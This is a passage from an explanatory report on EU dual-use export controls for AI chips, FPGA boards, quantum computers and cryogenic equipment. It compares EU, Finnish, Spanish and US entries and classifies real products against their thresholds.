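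As a result, a German data centre needs an EU licence to sell a used H100 to a Chinese company but not to rent one to it. The data centre may need an American licence for the rental if the volume of computing is significant.

### How much the EU entry can reach

Most AI chips never pass through the EU, so the entry does not apply to them. Those that do are mainly imports, and the entry applies when they leave again. This affects distributors, companies that build servers in Europe, and cloud providers that move equipment between regions. The list also covers used goods, so the entry will apply when European data centres replace their H100s and sell the old ones abroad.

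The regulation applies more narrowly to a European broker who arranges a sale of chips from Taiwan to China. The broker may need a licence if they know, or the authorities have told them, that the chips could be used for certain weapons or military purposes. The regulation does not control an ordinary commercial sale in which the chips never enter EU territory. US rules can cover that sale because they apply to foreign-made chips as well as foreign-made lithography machines.

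The EU entry gives governments more influence over European chip designers, who are still few. The French company VSORA advertises 3,200 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for its Jotunn8, a TPP of 25,600. The Dutch company Axelera AI gives 629 trillion at 8 bits for its Europa chip, a TPP of about 5,000, which is above the US threshold and below the EU's.

Export controls can apply to a listed design before any chip is made. The list generally covers the know-how for developing and producing listed electronics, so a European designer that sends its production files to a factory in Taiwan probably needs a licence. But if the factory then ships the finished chips straight to a customer in India, the chip entry does not apply, because the chips are not exported from the EU.

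### The Finnish list

Finland controlled AI chips 14 months before the EU did. Aalto University's *National control list* (2024), an unofficial translation of the Finnish rules in force from 15 September 2024, contains an entry 3A901.c with the same threshold of 6,000. The Finnish entry differs from the EU one in three ways:

- **Transfer rate.** The chip must also be able to exchange data with other chips, not counting volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The EU entry has no such condition. The US used one in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's peak AI performance but slower links. The H800 meets the EU test and fails the Finnish one.
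- **Analogue chips.** Finland also covers chips that calculate with continuous signals, such as voltages or light, and counts their operations at 8 bits each. The EU entry is limited to digital processing units. The related Finnish entry for computers, 4A902, likewise includes analogue machines.
- **Bit length.** Finland counts the longest input or output of an operation, while the EU counts only the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and store the result in 32 bits. Read literally, the Finnish rule would multiply the H20's 296 trillion operations at 8 bits by 32, for a score of nearly 9,500, and the H20's links are fast enough to meet the other condition. The drafters may not have intended this, since their own example simply multiplies a speed at 16 bits by 16.

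Both entries are now in force. According to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, an exporter must use the EU number if the EU entry covers the chip, and the Finnish number if only the Finnish entry does.

In June 2026 the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs opened a consultation on removing items from the national list that the EU already controls (*Public consultation begins on amendments to legislation on export control of dual-use*, 2026). The chip entry may survive because it does not completely duplicate an EU control. For Finland, Lester's summary of the national lists published that July mentions only high-performance chips and related computers and technology. The ministry published the consultation responses in August, and its notices up to mid-October do not report that the amendment had been adopted (*Export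 Control News*, 2026).

### Programmable chips and the 2026 additions

The 2025 update also added 3A502.i, which covers circuit boards and other equipment with field-programmable logic devices, chips whose internal circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. The best-known type is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which engineers use in areas such as radar, telecommunications and chip testing. An older entry, 3A001.a.7, covers the chips themselves if they have more than 700 inputs and outputs or very fast data links. The new entry's criterion is the amount of logic on the whole board.

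The unit of measurement is the lookup table, a small memory that stores the right output for every combination of inputs. An FPGA contains many thousands of them. The entry adds up the inputs of all the lookup tables and sets the limit at 1,800,000. In the annex's example, a board carries two FPGAs, each with 150,000 lookup tables of six inputs:

2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

This board is only just covered. It would also be covered if it had a single FPGA with 300,000 such tables, and a board can be listed even if none of its chips are. The Finnish ministry counts these boards, but not AI chips, among the items that were new to Finland in 2025.

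AEB reports that the annex of November 2026 expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501 and added semiconductor power switches and inductive absolute rotary encoders, sensors that measure the angle of a shaft. According to the Brussels Times, the additions include "some advanced computing integrated circuits and electronic assemblies". Neither source gives thresholds, so the new text may cover chips, such as the A100, that fell outside the 2025 entry.

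## The third case: a quantum computer and its cooling equipment

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which are physical systems, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, that can be in a combination of both states. A program changes the qubits through operations called gates. One of these, the C-NOT gate, flips one qubit depending on the state of another. C-NOT gates and single-qubit gates are together enough to build any quantum computation.

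Engineers judge a quantum computer largely by how many qubits it has and how often its two-qubit gates fail, since these usually fail more often than single-qubit gates. Entry 4A506 of the EU list uses the same two measures, counting physical qubits (qubits before any error correction) and taking the average error of C-NOT gates between neighbouring qubits.

### Eight bands

The European Commission's 2025 text sets a separate error limit for each range of numbers of qubits. The November 2026 annex may have changed these figures.

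| Physical qubits | Covered if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.0001 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.001 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.002 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.003 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.004 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.005 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The limits probably loosen as the machines grow because a large machine can combine many unreliable physical qubits into a few reliable "logical" ones. The surface code, the best-studied way of doing this, helps once physical errors fall below roughly 0.01, and every limit in the table is below that. The last band does not fit this explanation because it includes machines too error-prone to be useful.

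The biggest step in the C-NOT error limit is at 100 qubits, where the limit rises tenfold. At an error of 0.0008, a 100-qubit machine needs a licence under this entry, but a 99-qubit machine does not.

A qubit counts only if it meets three conditions. It must be "fully controlled", so that the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read the result. It must be "connected", meaning that the machine can perform a two-qubit gate between any pair of its working qubits. This connection can be indirect. On a chip where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, the machine can pass a state along the chip to where the gate can be performed. The qubit must also be "working", or able to take part in general-purpose quantum computation at the accuracy given in the system's specifications. A 105-qubit chip with six dead qubits has 99 working qubits, which puts it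 in the first band.

Switching off a few good qubits in software is less likely to help an exporter. The annex exempts some frequency changers, which can drive uranium centrifuges, if the manufacturer has locked their performance below the threshold. 4A506 has no such exemption, and its technical notes refer to what the computer can do.

The entry excludes adiabatic or annealing machines. These start in a simple physical state and change the conditions gradually, so that the qubits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good answer to an optimisation problem. Because they do not run a sequence of gates, a C-NOT error rate means little for them, and today's annealers cannot run the best-known code-breaking algorithm at a useful scale. Without the exclusion, the last band would cover the Advantage2, which has more than 4,400 qubits and is made by the Canadian-founded company D-Wave.

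### Classifying real machines

None of the three gate-based machines below meets the 2025 criteria, going by the manufacturers' figures.

| Machine | Qubits | Published two-qubit error | Limit for its band | Entry 4A506 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQM Radiance (Finland) | 54 | about 0.005 | 0.0001 | Not covered |
| Quantinuum Helios (US and UK) | 98 | about 0.0008 | 0.0001 | Not covered |
| IBM Heron, second version (US) | 156 | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0.001 | Not covered |

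Helios, launched in November 2025, is one of the most accurate quantum computers on the market. It is not on the list, but it would be if it had two more qubits at the same accuracy. Quantinuum plans a 192-qubit successor for 2027. Entry 4A506 will cover that machine if its error stays at or below 0.001.

A quantum computer is harder to classify when it is close to a limit. Manufacturers often publish the median error instead of the average, and give it for a gate other than C-NOT. Building a C-NOT from that gate takes extra operations, which add a little error. The figure also changes whenever engineers recalibrate the machine, and the annex does not prescribe a test.

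Some quantum computers are hard to classify. In November 2025 the French company Pasqal announced that it had installed a 200-qubit machine for the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. The machine began in an analogue mode, in which lasers steer the interactions of a whole group of atoms, and a gate-based mode was planned for later. Entry 4A506 applies to gate-based machines and to "one-way" machines, which compute through a series of measurements. It does not mention analogue machines, so a machine limited to that mode is probably outside the entry. A gate-based 200-qubit machine would be covered if its error were 0.002 or less.

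### The refrigerator and other supporting items

The update also added equipment and materials for building quantum computers. The last column gives the matching entry on the US Commerce Control List.

| Item | Threshold in the 2025 EU text | EU entry | US entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The eight bands above | 4A506 | 4A906 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K, for more than 48 hours | 3A504.a | 3A904 |
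| Two-stage pulse tube coolers | Able to stay below 4 K, with at least 1.5 watts of cooling at or below 4.2 K | 3A504.b | 3A904 |
| Cryogenic chips | CMOS chips designed to work at or below 4.5 K | 3A501.a.15 | 3A901 |
| Parametric amplifiers | Designed for use below 1 K at 2 to 15 GHz, with a noise figure below 0.015 dB | 3A501.b.13 | 3A901 |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | Able to test at or below 4.5 K and take wafers of at least 100 mm | 3B504 | 3B904 |
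| Purified silicon and germanium | Less than 0.08% of unwanted isotopes | 3C507 to 3C509 | 3C907 to 3C909 |

Superconducting qubits work at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero (0 K), because heat would disturb their states. A pulse tube cooler first brings the equipment down to about 4 K. A dilution refrigerator then cools the qubits to their operating temperature by mixing two isotopes of helium, which absorbs heat. Cables and amplifiers bring in heat, and more qubits require more of them, so a larger machine generally needs more cooling power.

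The Finnish company Bluefors sells models on both sides of the 600-microwatt limit. Its LD400 provides about 400 microwatts at 0.1 K and the larger XLD1000 about 1,000, so 3A504.a covers only the XLD1000. The PT415, a pulse tube cooler from Bluefors's American subsidiary Cryomech, is rated at exactly 1.5 watts at 4.2 K, so 3A504.b covers it. Physicists use such equipment for many other purposes, including dark-matter detectors, and the entry makes no exception for them.

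A listed refrigerator can also create a licence requirement for an unlisted computer. Under a general note to the annex, exporters may not avoid a control by shipping a listed component inside unlisted goods if the component is a principal element of the goods and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Whether a component is a principal element depends on factors such as its value and the know-how in it. A large dilution refrigerator is expensive and reusable, so a 54-qubit computer sold with an XLD1000 refrigerator may well need a licence.

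The other items address particular engineering problems:

- Cryogenic chips let engineers put control electronics close to the qubits, which reduces the number of cables running into the refrigerator.
- Parametric amplifiers strengthen the very weak microwave signal that shows the state of a superconducting qubit, while adding almost as little noise as physics allows.
- Wafer probers test cold chips while they are still on the wafer. Without one, a manufacturer has to cut out each chip, mount it and cool it separately.
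- Purified silicon and germanium are materials for qubits that store information in the spin of an electron or a similar charge carrier. About 5% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nuclei are slightly magnetic and disturb the qubit. The three entries cover crystal layers, gases such as silicon hydride, and solid silicon, germanium and their oxides.

A specially designed component has the same control status as the equipment it is made for, so an amplifier made for an unlisted quantum computer may not need a licence. This rule does not apply to cryogenic chips, which stay on the list whatever machine they are for.

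### One text in many countries

The EU text closely follows earlier national rules. Spain issued its list in May 2023, and France issued an order on quantum computers and their enabling technologies in February 2024. The UK, Germany, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls that year.

The German version, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union, has the same eight bands, the same definitions and the same exclusion for annealers. It also has matching entries for cooling equipment, cryogenic chips, amplifiers and wafer probers, but none for purified silicon or germanium. Germany did not require a licence to export these items to the EU001 countries. The UK replaced its entries with a version of the 500 series on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

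So many governments probably did not arrive at 34 qubits independently. The French authorities told New Scientist in 2024 that the limits came from scientific analysis and years of negotiation within Wassenaar, but would not say who had done the analysis. No government seems to have published the analysis.

An ordinary computer can still simulate a quantum computer at the lowest limit, 34 qubits. A full simulation of that size has to store 2³⁴ numbers, which takes about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and a single large server can hold that much. The storage needed becomes unmanageable at around 50 qubits. The theory that the limits mark the point where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum computer therefore does not explain the lowest one. The first band may have been set low as a precaution, with a very strict error limit to keep existing machines out of it.

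### The US exception for equivalent controls

BIS issued the US version on 6 September 2024. Its quantum computer entry, 4A906, uses the same bands as the EU's. The rule requires a licence for nearly all destinations, but under a new exception called Implemented Export Controls, exporters can ship an item without a licence to a country that BIS recognises as having an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps a table of the countries that qualify for each entry.

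This gave other governments a reason to copy the text, since their companies could then buy American quantum equipment with less delay. But the EU listing does not automatically make every member state eligible, because BIS decides which countries to add to the table.

### Why Spain still lists quantum computers

The Ministerio de Economía, Comercio y Empresa's *Orden ECM/536/2026, de 29 de mayo* (2026) kept Spain's entry after 4A506 came into force, though Spain could have been expected to drop it because national lists cannot repeat Annex I. Entry 4A901 of the new Spanish list, in force since 5 June 2026, still has the same eight bands, although the order's preamble says that Spain retains national controls only where EU law does not yet cover the field.

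The text of the Spanish order still contains the quantum entry, although other accounts of the list disagree about it. Baker McKenzie's *Spain's Export Controls Regime*, which reports on a briefing by Spanish trade officials, counts quantum computing among the technologies that moved to the EU list. The EU's information note of May 2026 gives no quantum entry for Spain, but Lester's summary of the July compilation does.

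Spain may have kept 4A901 because its software entry, 4D901, refers to it to define quantum computers. 4D901 covers software specially designed for developing or producing complete quantum computers, as well as qubit chips and control components. The EU's 4D001 covers such software only for the chips and components. The preamble also mentions a particular focus on software and related technology. But the drafters could have referred to the EU's 4A506 instead, as they did with 3A504 in a new entry on cooling technology, so 4A901 may be a leftover.

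Two other Spanish entries clearly go further than the EU's 2025 list. One covers optical chips with at least 70 addressable channels and components for producing or detecting single photons, which are useful in light-based quantum computers. The other covers closed-circuit helium refrigeration plants with at least 300 watts of cooling power at 4.5 K, far larger than the refrigerators in 3A504.

### Licensing delays, South Korea and research

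The European Quantum Industry Consortium, an industry association, wants faster licensing and the addition of South Korea to EU001. According to Ivezic's *Quantum Export Controls* (2026), the consortium's position paper has no data on how long licences take. This is a serious weakness because, without such data, nobody can tell whether European companies are losing sales because of delays.

Baker McKenzie's account of the Spanish officials' briefing gives a legal maximum of six months for licence applications, with most resolved in under three and some low-risk cases in about 15 days. These figures come from the administration and cover Spanish licensing in general, so they are weak evidence about quantum equipment or about Finland, where Bluefors and IQM are based. A three-month wait could still matter to a small company competing with a supplier that needs no licence.

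The request on South Korea has a stronger basis. The country belongs to Wassenaar and is a close partner of many EU governments. A Finnish company can use EU001 to send a large dilution refrigerator to Japan, but needs an individual or other specific licence to send the same one to South Korea. However, adding South Korea to EU001 would ease exports of much more than quantum technology, because EU001 covers nearly all of Annex I. Adding the quantum entries to EU002, the narrower authorisation that already includes South Korea, would address the complaint more directly.

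Universities face a different difficulty, because the update may bring some research and development within the controls for the first time (Cooley, *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List*, 2025). The annex exempts "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. It also exempts information already in the public domain and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

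The research exemption covers know-how but not equipment, so a university still needs a licence to send a listed refrigerator to a partner in Seoul. The exemption is also limited to basic research, and much quantum research has a practical aim. A study of why a certain material disturbs qubits probably qualifies, but a project to bring a 100-qubit processor's error below 0.001 probably does not. Researchers on such a project may need a licence to send unpublished production details to a colleague outside the EU.

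The rules on foreign staff are looser in the EU than in the United States. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, though BIS eased this rule for quantum technology with a general licence. The EU has no such rule, so a laboratory in Delft can normally explain a listed design to a Chinese employee in the building, but needs a licence to email it to them while the employee is in China. Sanctions and the controls on technical assistance for weapons-related uses can still apply.

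The main security argument for controlling quantum computers is that a large one could break the public-key encryption that protects much internet traffic and many government communications. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under one million, assuming a gate error of 0.001.

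Helios has 98 qubits, so machines in the lower bands cannot break such keys. The controls are meant to slow the spread of the technology before anyone builds a machine that can, and the falling estimates are a good reason not to wait. The controls' effect on China is less certain. Chinese researchers built a 105-qubit superconducting processor, Zuchongzhi 3.0, and Chinese companies make their own dilution refrigerators. Controls on European equipment can slow that work and make it more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop it.
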